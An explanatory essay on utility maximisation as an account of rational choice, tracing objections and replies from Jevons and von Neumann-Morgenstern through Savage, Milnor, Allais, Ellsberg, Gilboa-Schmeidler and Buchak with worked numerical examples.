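# Utility maximisation as a definition of rational behaviour, and the case against it since the 1940s

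## What the definition says and what it would have to deliver

Utility maximisation is the standard account of rational behaviour in economics and decision theory. On this account, a person behaves rationally by choosing the available option with the highest utility, a number that represents how well the option serves the person's wants. Some writers define utility in terms of rationality, as the economist Jacob Marschak did in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), where he defined it as the quantity whose average value the rational man maximises. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two founders of game theory, had already denied in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that maximising was a satisfactory definition of rational behaviour, because nobody had clearly stated the maximum problem for people whose results depend on one another's choices.

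### From felt satisfaction to a ranking

Economists took the word "utility" from the utilitarians, moral philosophers who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. William Stanley Jevons, who helped to bring calculus into economics, used the word in much the same way. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he set out to treat the subject "as a Calculus of Pleasure and Pain", and wrote that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". He admitted that he had no instrument for measuring pleasure and that a unit of it is hard even to conceive. So he worked back from people's behaviour, as recorded in market prices, much as a physicist measures gravity by the motion of a pendulum.

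Jevons needed less measurement than his critics supposed. A buyer stops buying sugar when a little more would give exactly as much pleasure as the money it costs, and finding that point does not require estimating the total pleasure sugar gives. Jevons also did not compare one person's feelings with another's. He thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another and that no one could ever tell.

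This account is circular. Jevons quoted with approval Alexander Bain's remark that the greater of two pleasures is the one that sways the action, since the action alone determines which is greater. If so, the claim that people choose the greater pleasure cannot turn out false, and it is unclear what pleasure adds. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on preferences, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should confine themselves to saying which of two things a person ranks higher. John Hicks and Roy Allen took up this argument in 1934, though they still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938, when he sought a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Rationality*).

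Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, points out a problem this change created. Jevons had reduced every desire to a single dimension, pleasure, so it followed that a person can compare any two options, and will do so consistently, much as anyone can compare two lengths. Once economists stopped treating utility as pleasure, they needed another reason why a person should be able to rank any two options, and do so consistently.

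### How a ranking becomes a set of numbers

A preference relation is a person's ranking of options, two at a time, as better, worse or equally good. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe it as the answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options. Preferences are complete if the person has an answer for every pair. They are transitive if a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Completeness requires more than a person may need to make a choice. For example, a shopper who prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without having an opinion on how D compares with E.

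A utility function assigns numbers to options, giving a higher number to an option the person prefers and equal numbers to options they find equally good. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has one. Their procedure gives 1 to the least-liked option or options, 2 to the least-liked of those that remain, and so on. If Jill prefers a mango to an apple, finds an apple and a pear equally good, and prefers either of them to a turnip, the turnip gets 1, the apple and the pear get 2 each, and the mango gets 3.

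The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, uses a sheet of lined paper to show why the proof needs both properties. Jill writes her options on the lines, with better ones higher up. If she could not compare an option with the others, she would have no line to put it on. If she preferred the mango to the apple, the apple to the turnip and the turnip to the mango, she would have to write the mango both above and below the turnip, and no set of numbers can represent those preferences.

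Many other numbers would represent Jill's ranking equally well. Each column below is a utility function for that ranking, and the last uses figures from an example by Osborne and Rubinstein.

| Option | Counting up from the bottom | The same, squared | Other numbers in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Apple | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Pear | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Turnip | 1 | 1 | −17 |

Let *u* be a utility function for Jill and *f* any increasing function. Then *f*(*u*(*x*)) ≥ *f*(*u*(*y*)) exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*), which holds exactly when Jill ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. The new numbers therefore encode the same ranking. Anything that differs between the columns has no meaning, including the relative sizes of the gaps. In the first column, the mango is as far above the apple as the apple is above the turnip, while in the last the two gaps are 6 and 16. Economists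 call utility of this kind ordinal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared it to temperature in the days when people knew only that one body felt warmer than another.

Ordinal utility is therefore not something a person could seek or accumulate. Jill does not take the mango because it has more utility, just as a runner does not win because of the number 1 beside her name in the results. Hausman points out that when economists describe Jill as maximising utility, they mean only that she ranks no feasible option above the one she chooses.

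### Robinson Crusoe's problem

Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, is the case where the definition works. Von Neumann and Morgenstern borrowed the example from the Austrian school of economists. Crusoe has certain goods and certain wants, and his task is to combine the goods to get the greatest satisfaction. Everything that affects the result is either under his control or follows fixed physical or statistical laws, and none of it depends on what anyone else wants.

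Say he has four hours a day to divide, in whole hours, between fishing and gathering fruit, and each further hour at either task brings him less than the hour before.

| Hours fishing | Hours gathering | Utility from fish | Utility from fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| 2 | 2 | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

He should split the day evenly. If he replaced his second hour of gathering with a third hour of fishing, he would gain 4 and lose 5. If he replaced his second hour of fishing with a third hour of gathering, he would gain 2 and lose 7.

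Squaring the totals doesn't change the answer, since the largest total, 30, also has the largest square. But if we square the fish and fruit columns separately and then add them, a whole day's fishing comes out highest, with 529 against 458 for the even split. The freedom to renumber applies to Crusoe's ranking of whole days, but building that ranking by adding up its parts requires knowing more than the order within each part.

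Crusoe can still calculate his best plan when chance is involved. Suppose storms ruin the fishing on three days in four, and he must plan before he knows the weather. His fish are then worth, on average, a quarter of the figures above, and his best plan is to fish for one hour and gather for three, which is worth 17.5, compared with 17.25 for the even split. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the weather this way, as a statistical matter that averaging can handle. But averaging depends on the sizes of the numbers, and a ranking gives only their order, so justifying the averaging requires further axioms about gambles.

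Adding goods and tasks would lengthen Crusoe's table but would not change the kind of problem he faces. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called his difficulties technical, not conceptual. They also made the large assumption that people know all the relevant physical facts and can do whatever calculations those facts require. They set aside the question of what people actually know and can calculate because it was too vast to take up alongside their own.

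### Three tests

A definition of "rational" as "utility-maximising" has to sort acts into rational and irrational ones. This requirement gives three tests, and Crusoe's problem passes all of them.

- Does a maximum exist? Among finitely many options at least one always ranks as high as all the rest. Infinite sets offer no such guarantee. Someone who may name any sum of money and keep it, and who always prefers more, has no best answer, so that every sum she could name would count as irrational.
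- Is it clear which function is to be maximised? Crusoe has only one. If he wanted as much food as possible and also as much rest as possible, he would have two, and telling him to maximise would be no help until somebody settled how much food makes up for an hour's rest.
- Does the instruction pick out an act, up to ties? Sugden calls a theory of choice determinate if a full account of a person's desires and beliefs fixes a unique course of action for every contingency, except where the person is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted much the same from a solution: rules of conduct for every situation that could arise, including those that other people's irrational behaviour brings about.

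A person can have a best option even when no utility function represents their preferences. A filmgoer might want to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Preferences like these, in which one feature has absolute priority and another only breaks ties, are called lexicographic. In a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns, a utility function can represent them. Osborne and Rubinstein multiply the row number by 50, subtract the column number and add 1, which gives utilities from 1 to 2,000. But if both features vary continuously between 0 and 1, no utility function can represent these preferences.

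Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to Gérard Debreu. For each value *x* of the leading feature, the utilities of (*x*, 0) and (*x*, 1) would have to mark off a stretch of the number line, and the stretches for different values of *x* could not overlap. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as points between 0 and 1, which Georg Cantor's diagonal argument rules out. Yet the person still has a best option, (1, 1), and can choose it without having any utility to maximise.

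### Description, representation and advice

The claim that rational people maximise utility has three uses, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

If the definition is used to describe behaviour, what people do can refute it. Pareto already had doubts. *Rationality, Irrationality and Economic Cognition* (Whalley, 2005) quotes his remark that man is "a very imperfect scale" for weighing satisfactions. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire that asks people to compare nine holiday packages, two at a time, in 36 questions. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them never violated transitivity. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of the respondents were inconsistent on a set of three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with the hotel, the food and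 the price listed in a different order. These results are good evidence that people's rankings are not perfectly transitive, though they come from a questionnaire that its authors call long and exhausting. They are weak evidence about what people ought to do because, as Hausman remarks of such slips, errors in arithmetic do not show that the rules of arithmetic are mistaken.

Samuelson's programme belongs to the second use, in which the numbers merely represent choices that are consistent with one another. Consistency requires that, for any two options *x* and *y*, if Jill chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, she never chooses only *y* from a set that contains both. She would break this rule if she took the mango from a full fruit bowl and then the apple from a bowl of just mango and apple. If she never breaks it, one can construct a complete and transitive ranking in which her choices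 are always at the top among the options available. This result is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone who obeys certain axioms chooses as if maximising some function.

Someone who meets the definition chooses as if they were following a ranking of the options. Blume and Easley observe that this ranking only redescribes the choices it was inferred from, so even if someone has chosen consistently from the sets of options already observed, we can't infer what they will choose from a new set. Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison although he could in fact elope with Juliet, and it would be absurd to conclude that he prefers death to Juliet, because he thinks she is dead.

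Consistency also depends on what counts as the same option. Suppose Jack prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The cycle disappears if "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*" are treated as different options, but anyone's choices can be made consistent this way. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hausman cites, proposes distinguishing two outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That seems right for the Paris weekends, where the order of the words should not matter. But it requires someone to judge what it is rational to care about before testing for consistency, and the theorem was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

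When the claim is offered as advice, its defenders usually appeal to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who held that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, reason can correct a false belief or find better means to an end, but it cannot supply the end, and a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement. Maximising utility looks like the natural modern form of this view, since economists take preferences as given and ask only whether the act serves them.

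Sugden argues that Hume gives no direct reason why preferences should be transitive, because passions that are simply there cannot be inconsistent with one another. Nor does Hume give any reason to think that a person's desires and beliefs always settle what to do. Jevons could fill both gaps with his psychology of a single pleasure, a factual claim that might be true. His successors gave up the psychology but called the same properties, transitivity and completeness, axioms of rationality. The most common defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the trader but together leave the trader worse off for certain. Blume and Easley complain that undergraduate textbooks use this argument to introduce the theory of consumer demand, which is about what people actually do. The argument shows at most that people would do well to have transitive preferences.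 Completeness lacks even that support. Hausman accepts transitivity as a requirement of reason but sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some pairs of options, and he suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies.

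## Uncertain results: the objection of 1941 and the reply from expected utility

Robinson Crusoe could plan around the storms because he knew how often they came and his utilities could sensibly be averaged. A business owner may have neither advantage. In *Econometrica* in 1941, the economist Gerhard Tintner argued that telling such a person to maximise profit gives her no guidance. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, restated the argument and called it the only really damaging attack on how economists reasoned about firms. He added that it applies equally to consumers and their utility.

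An act with an uncertain result has a range of possible profits, only one of which will occur, and the ranges for different acts overlap. Suppose a shipyard can either build a liner it has no buyer for or spend the year on repairs, and trade is as likely to boom as to slump.

| | Profit in a boom | Profit in a slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the liner | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| Do repairs | 30 | 10 | 20 |

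The liner earns more in a boom and less in a slump, and the owner has to choose before she knows which is coming, so neither act is the one that maximises profit. "Maximum profit" makes sense in hindsight, when she can say which act would have earned more, but it can't guide her choice. Going by the average would favour the liner, but Alchian objected that the average leaves out the spread, which is what makes the decision hard. She could instead replace each spread of possible profits with the sure sum she considers just as good, but to name that sum she must already know how much the risk bothers her. Alchian thought it reasonable to look for the best spread, but denied that profit alone could identify it.

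Tintner slightly overstated the problem. If a cheaper paint raised the profit on repairs to 32 in a boom and 12 in a slump, the old and new spreads would overlap, yet the owner should obviously buy the paint because it raises profit in both cases. His objection applies only when different acts do best in different circumstances, as they usually do.

### Survival without calculation

Alchian proposed that economists stop asking what firms maximise. A firm survives if it makes a positive profit, whatever the reasoning behind its decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of them planned it. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes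 course.

Long success does not prove good judgement either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if heirs took over from the players, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by luck alone, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started out and what risks they took.

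With this argument, an economist can predict which kinds of firm will become common without believing that anyone maximises anything. That saves much of economics, but not the definition of rational behaviour as utility maximisation. The shipyard owner still does not know what to build. Survival is also a poor test of rationality if, as Alchian himself expected, greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful.

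### Measuring utility with gambles

In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli had already proposed averaging the logarithm of a player's wealth, which rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, instead of averaging money. He wanted to explain why no sensible person would stake a fortune on the Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss of a coin until heads comes up, so that the average winnings are infinite. But he gave no reason why a particular person's utility should follow a logarithm. Von Neumann and Morgenstern cited a later paper by Tintner when they discussed whether averaging was legitimate, and they found a way to get the numbers from the person's own choices.

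The method first assigns a utility of 1 to the shipyard owner's best result, a profit of 100, and 0 to her worst, a loss of 40. She then says what chance of gaining 100, with a loss of 40 otherwise, she would find exactly as good as a sure profit of 10. If she answers 60%, her utility for a profit of 10 is 0.6. The table gives the answers of two owners, one more cautious than the other, and the average utility of each act.

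| | Loss of 40 | Profit of 10 | Profit of 30 | Profit of 100 | Liner | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious owner | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| Bolder owner | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

The cautious owner should do repairs and the bolder one should build the liner.

Averaging is the right operation because of how the owners arrived at their utilities. Repairs give the cautious owner an even chance of 10 or 30. She finds the 10 exactly as good as a 60% chance of 100, and the 30 exactly as good as a 75% chance of 100, with a loss of 40 as the alternative in both cases. If those gambles replace the two profits, repairs give her a 67.5% chance of 100, while the liner gives her only a 50% chance of 100, with the same alternative. Averaging her utilities therefore gives her overall chance of the better result.

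That argument relied on several assumptions about her preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible results with a stated probability for each. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* names these assumptions as follows.

- **Completeness and transitivity.** She can rank every pair of lotteries, and her rankings fit together.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. However attractive *A* is, a small enough chance of it has as little influence as one likes.
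- **Independence.** She ranks lottery *L* at least as high as *M* exactly when she ranks "*L* with probability *p*, otherwise *N*" at least as high as "*M* with probability *p*, otherwise *N*", for any third lottery *N* and any *p* above zero.
- **Reduction.** Only the final probabilities matter to her, so a half chance of a half chance is the same as a quarter.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated equally good prospects as a single utility, which let them substitute one prospect for another without listing independence as a separate axiom.

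If a person's preferences obey these axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that she ranks *L* at least as high as *M* exactly when *L* has at least as much expected utility. For a lottery that gives results *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the expected utility is

*EU* = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

The function is unique apart from its zero and unit, which are conventions, as they are for temperature. Any other function whose averages match the same preferences has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. Squaring Crusoe's totals did not change his choice, but squaring the cautious owner's four utilities does change the owner's. They become 0, 0.36, 0.5625 and 1, still in the right order, but the average for repairs drops to 0.46, below the liner's 0.5. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities now matter. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's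 example, a person likes tea best, then coffee, then milk. If she prefers a cup of coffee to a toss-up between tea and milk, then coffee is further above milk than tea is above coffee.

Expected utility also avoids Alchian's complaint that an average ignores the spread of outcomes. In *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, Marschak (1951) considered a firm that goes bankrupt if its losses use up its reserves. He set the firm's utility equal to its profit if it survives and to a negative figure, −*v*, if it does not. If the loss of 40 would bankrupt the shipyard, the liner has an expected utility of 50 − *v*/2 and repairs have 20, so the yard should choose repairs whenever *v* is more than 60.

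So the owner does have something to maximise, but the theorem only puts numbers to a ranking of lotteries that the first axiom assumes she already has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate. They also wondered whether people might enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake, and concluded that their axioms left no consistent way to express such a taste. The owner can use their theory to extend her simple preferences to complicated cases, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer repairs unless they have already given the answers behind the 0.60 and the 0.75.

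### Getting the probabilities from choices too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities to be frequencies in a long run of cases. Coin tosses and storms have such frequencies, but there may be none for a slump in trade next year. They mentioned in a footnote that one could derive probability and utility together, and Savage did so in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

Savage described a decision by listing the states the world might be in, the available acts, and the result of each act in each state. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The utilities in brackets are only illustrative.

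| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

If the egg is rotten with probability *p*, the three acts are worth 10 − 10*p*, 9 − 2*p* and 7 + *p*. The cook should use the bowl if *p* is below 1/8, the saucer if it is between 1/8 and 2/3, and the bin if it is above 2/3. Conversely, a cook with these utilities who reaches for the saucer is acting as if the probability lay between 1/8 and 2/3. Savage's way of comparing probabilities did not need utilities. A person who would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows treats rain as more probable.

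Savage laid down seven postulates. The most important for what followed is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some state, that state should not affect which act a person prefers. He proved that anyone who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities for the states and a utility function for the results, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Her choices determine the probabilities completely, and the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

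Savage's theorem is the fullest answer to Tintner because it requires no frequencies. But the economist Ken Binmore points out that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside what he called a small world. Binmore adds that Savage would clearly have regarded the worlds of macroeconomics and finance as large. A shipyard betting on next year's trade faces a similar world, so the theorem may not apply to it.

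### When nobody will name a probability

Some people will say they have no idea how likely the various states are. Frank Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for this situation and used "risk" where the probabilities are known. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor studied rules for choosing in such cases. The opponent is nature, which, unlike a human rival, has no stake in the result. One of his examples has four acts and four states. Here the acts are crops, the states are kinds of season, and the first four columns of figures are utilities.

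| | Dry | Mild | Wet | Frosty | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Oats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Grapes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Beans | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Four well-known rules pick four different crops. Equal weighting, which economists associate with Laplace, treats the states as equally probable because there is no reason to favour any of them, and it selects wheat. Abraham Wald's rule compares only the worst case of each crop and selects oats. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each crop's best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) dates his notes on it for the Cowles Commission to 1951. The rule selects grapes if the weight on the best case is above one quarter, because grapes then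 score more than the 1 that oats guarantee. The regret rule, which Sinn (1980) traces to Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951, measures how far each crop falls short of the best result available in each season and selects the crop whose largest shortfall is smallest. It selects beans, which never fall short by more than 1.

A small change to the farm shows what is wrong with each rule.

Suppose the farmer starts to distinguish mild seasons with an early spring from mild seasons with a late one, although the difference affects no crop. There are now five states, and the average for grapes rises to 1.6 while the average for wheat rises only to 1.4. If she weights the states equally, she therefore switches from wheat to grapes, even though only her description of the seasons has changed.

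Or suppose a dry season costs her 2 whatever she plants. That loss seems irrelevant to her choice of crop, but it lowers the worst case for oats to −1 and leaves the worst case for wheat at 0, so Wald's rule now selects wheat. Hurwicz's rule has the same weakness. A subsidy of 4 in dry seasons, again regardless of the crop, raises the best case for wheat to 6 and leaves the best case for grapes at 4, so the rule no longer selects grapes.

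Neither of these changes affects what the regret rule recommends, but adding an option can. If the farmer could also grow melons, worth 5 in a dry season and nothing otherwise, the largest regret would rise to 4 for beans and 3 for wheat. The rule would then recommend wheat instead of beans, even though she wouldn't plant the melons.

Suppes (1955), in *Decision Processes*, reported Milnor's result that none of the four rules satisfies his whole list of desirable properties, and that each rule is the only one that satisfies a particular selection of them. Equal weighting is the only rule that ranks all the acts, does not depend on how acts or states are labelled, prefers an act that is better in every state, is unaffected by bonuses and losses that no act can change, and ranks two acts the same way whatever other acts are available. But its ranking can change when one state is split into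 two. So no rule, even one not yet proposed, can have those five properties and also be unaffected by the splitting of states.

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which property to give up, and people choose according to their purposes. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, treats the irrelevance of extra options as particularly important and the splitting of states as unimportant, and so favours equal weighting. Someone who thinks the list of states is arbitrary would instead give up the irrelevance of extra options.

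Savage's followers reply instead that the farmer has some opinion about frost, so she is not really ignorant. If she asks herself enough simple questions about bets, they say, she will find probabilities she can use. But her answers may be inconsistent, and if she could forget them and start again, she might arrive at quite different figures. In the early 1950s Hurwicz and the statistician I. J. Good each suggested a compromise in which she keeps every set of probabilities she finds reasonable and applies one of the cautious rules to the whole collection. This idea became important after Daniel Ellsberg's experiment.

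### Two problems that divide people from the axioms

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make in a way that expected utility rules out. Savage later set them out as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *B* | 0 | 500 | 100 |
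| *C* | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| *D* | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer *A* to *B*, because *A* makes them rich for certain. They also prefer *D* to *C*, because winning is unlikely either way and they might as well go for the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring *A* to *B* requires that

*u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.89 *u*(100) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and taking 0.89 *u*(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0). Preferring *D* to *C* requires the exact opposite. It doesn't help to suppose that extra money matters less to the rich, since the contradiction arises whatever the three utilities are. The culprit is independence, or in Savage's version the sure-thing principle. *A* and *B* differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where they are the same as *C* and *D*.

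Ellsberg's problem, from 1961, is an objection to the theory's use of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

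Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they like to know the odds. If a person's choices reflect probabilities, the first preference means that she thinks red more probable than black, and the second means that she thinks the reverse, since yellow counts equally towards both bets. Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so adjusting her utilities cannot remove the conflict. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was among those who wanted to choose this way.

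One defence of expected utility is that the tables omit something the person cares about, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recommends checking for this first. A person who chooses *B* and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing after a 99% chance of a fortune, and may be miserable about it. Had she chosen *D*, she would have expected to get nothing and would be less disappointed. If these are different results, the equations no longer contradict one another. The textbook makes the same point with an example from Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the only results are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", her preference violates expected utility, since the average of two numbers can't exceed both. If the result also includes "by a fair procedure", her preference is consistent with the theory.

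The mother's case is convincing, but the move is risky as a general defence because it would also excuse Jack's cycle of preferences. It also causes a problem within Savage's theory, which requires an imaginary act for every result that produces that result in all states. "Nothing, and bitter disappointment at one's bad luck" can't be the certain result of any act, because a person who was certain to get nothing would have had no bad luck to be disappointed at.

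### Functions that fit the preferences

The alternative is to accept the preferences and change the function. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did this for Ellsberg's problem in 1989. In their theory a person has a set of probability distributions instead of one. She works out an act's expected utility under each and judges the act by the lowest figure:

*V*(act) = the minimum, over all *P* in the set, of the act's expected utility under *P*.

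If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, and she considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible, a bet on red is worth 1/3. A bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because all 60 unknown balls may be black, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 whatever the mixture. She therefore prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg described. Her preferences are the same if she is less pessimistic and is sure that there are between 15 and 45 black balls. The bet on black is then worth 1/6 and the bet on "red or yellow" 1/2.

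Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom so that mixing two acts with a third must preserve their ranking only if the third gives the same result in every state. This restriction makes sense for the urn because black and yellow are each uncertain but together make up a known 60 balls. Adding a prize for yellow to a bet on black therefore removes the uncertainty, while adding it to a bet on red creates uncertainty. A critic will ask why each act should be judged only by the worst distribution in the set. One could instead follow Hurwicz and take a weighted average of the highest and lowest expectations, but Binmore argues that any weights except equal ones would be irrational. With equal weights, and if every mix of black and yellow balls is possible, red and black are both worth 1/3 and the two compound bets are both worth 2/3. If he is right, a person who uses Hurwicz's rule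 on this urn has no reason to avoid the unknown odds.

The theory does not explain Allais's example, because his tickets have known probabilities. The set then contains only one distribution, and the minimum is ordinary expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak addressed the example in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argued that two people may agree about how good and how probable each result is, and still reasonably disagree about how much a small chance of something better makes up for a large chance of something worse. Standard theory can represent that disagreement only as a difference in how much they value money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also describes this as strange, since someone might value every penny equally and still dislike risk.

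Buchak added a function *r* that represents a person's attitude to risk. Arrange an act's possible results from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting at least *x*ᵢ. The act's risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

A person starts with the utility of the worst result, since she is sure to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the probability of getting it. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula reduces to expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability. With this second function, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for 0, 100 and 500 million francs, *A* is worth 1 and *B* is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, while *C* is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and *D* is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore prefers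 *A* to *B* and *D* to *C*, as Allais said people do.

John Quiggin had proposed a similar formula in 1982 as a description of behaviour, whereas Buchak claims that hers describes rational behaviour. Her formula still uses a single set of probabilities, so Ellsberg's preferences contradict it just as they contradict Savage's theory.

### The dispute over independence

Expected utility has survived these rivals partly because the independence axiom looks so reasonable on its own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended the axiom by arguing that a lottery's results exclude one another. Butter may change how much a person wants bread, because she can have both. But if a lottery will give her either a holiday or a bicycle, she will never have both, so it is hard to see how the chance of the bicycle could make the holiday better or worse. Marschak compared the rule of maximising expected utility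 to the rule that a floor's area is its length times its width. People may break either rule, but they are then not acting reasonably. He also showed that, given some milder assumptions, maximising expected utility is equivalent to being willing to swap equally good lotteries for one another inside a larger lottery, so anyone who rejects the first must also reject the second.

Savage's experience with Allais's problem is evidence for this view. He first gave the answers that break his own principle. He then drew up the table of tickets, noticed that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference within either pair, and switched his preference from *D* to *C*. He said he felt he had corrected an error.

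The argument also has a version that unfolds in time. Suppose an assistant draws the ticket and announces only whether its number is 11 or lower. If it is, the person may choose between a sure 100 million and ten chances in eleven of 500 million. She faces this choice whether the higher-numbered tickets would have paid 100 million or nothing. Someone with Allais's preferences plans to take the sure sum in the first case and the gamble in the second. But after the announcement the higher-numbered tickets are out of play, and both cases offer the same prizes at the same odds. She will depart from one of her plans unless she lets a prize she can no longer win affect her choice. Philosophers have tried to turn this instability into a money pump. Her defenders reply that a plan can be worth sticking to because it was the best as a whole, or that she can foresee her change of mind and allow for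 it.

A more practical defence appeals to the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who receives £100,000 a year for ten years and can put each sum into a new venture with a 20% chance of paying tenfold. If she invests only the new money each year, she has an 89% chance of doing at least as well as someone who leaves it all in a bank at no interest, because a single success is enough. But if she stakes everything she has each year, she will almost certainly be bankrupt after ten. Averages are a good guide when there are many separate bets and each is small enough that she can survive losing it. Allais's problem is a single draw for life-changing sums, so the long run gives little reason to answer it in Savage's way.

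Buchak denies that the possible results of a lottery are as separate as von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument makes them. A guaranteed minimum is a property of the whole lottery, and ticket 12 helps to provide it even if ticket 1 comes up. On her view, a person who prefers *A* to *B* is not confused about which tickets matter. Defenders of independence answer that only one ticket will come up, and the person will receive only what is written on it. Calculation cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a rational person may care about the overall spread of results for its own sake.

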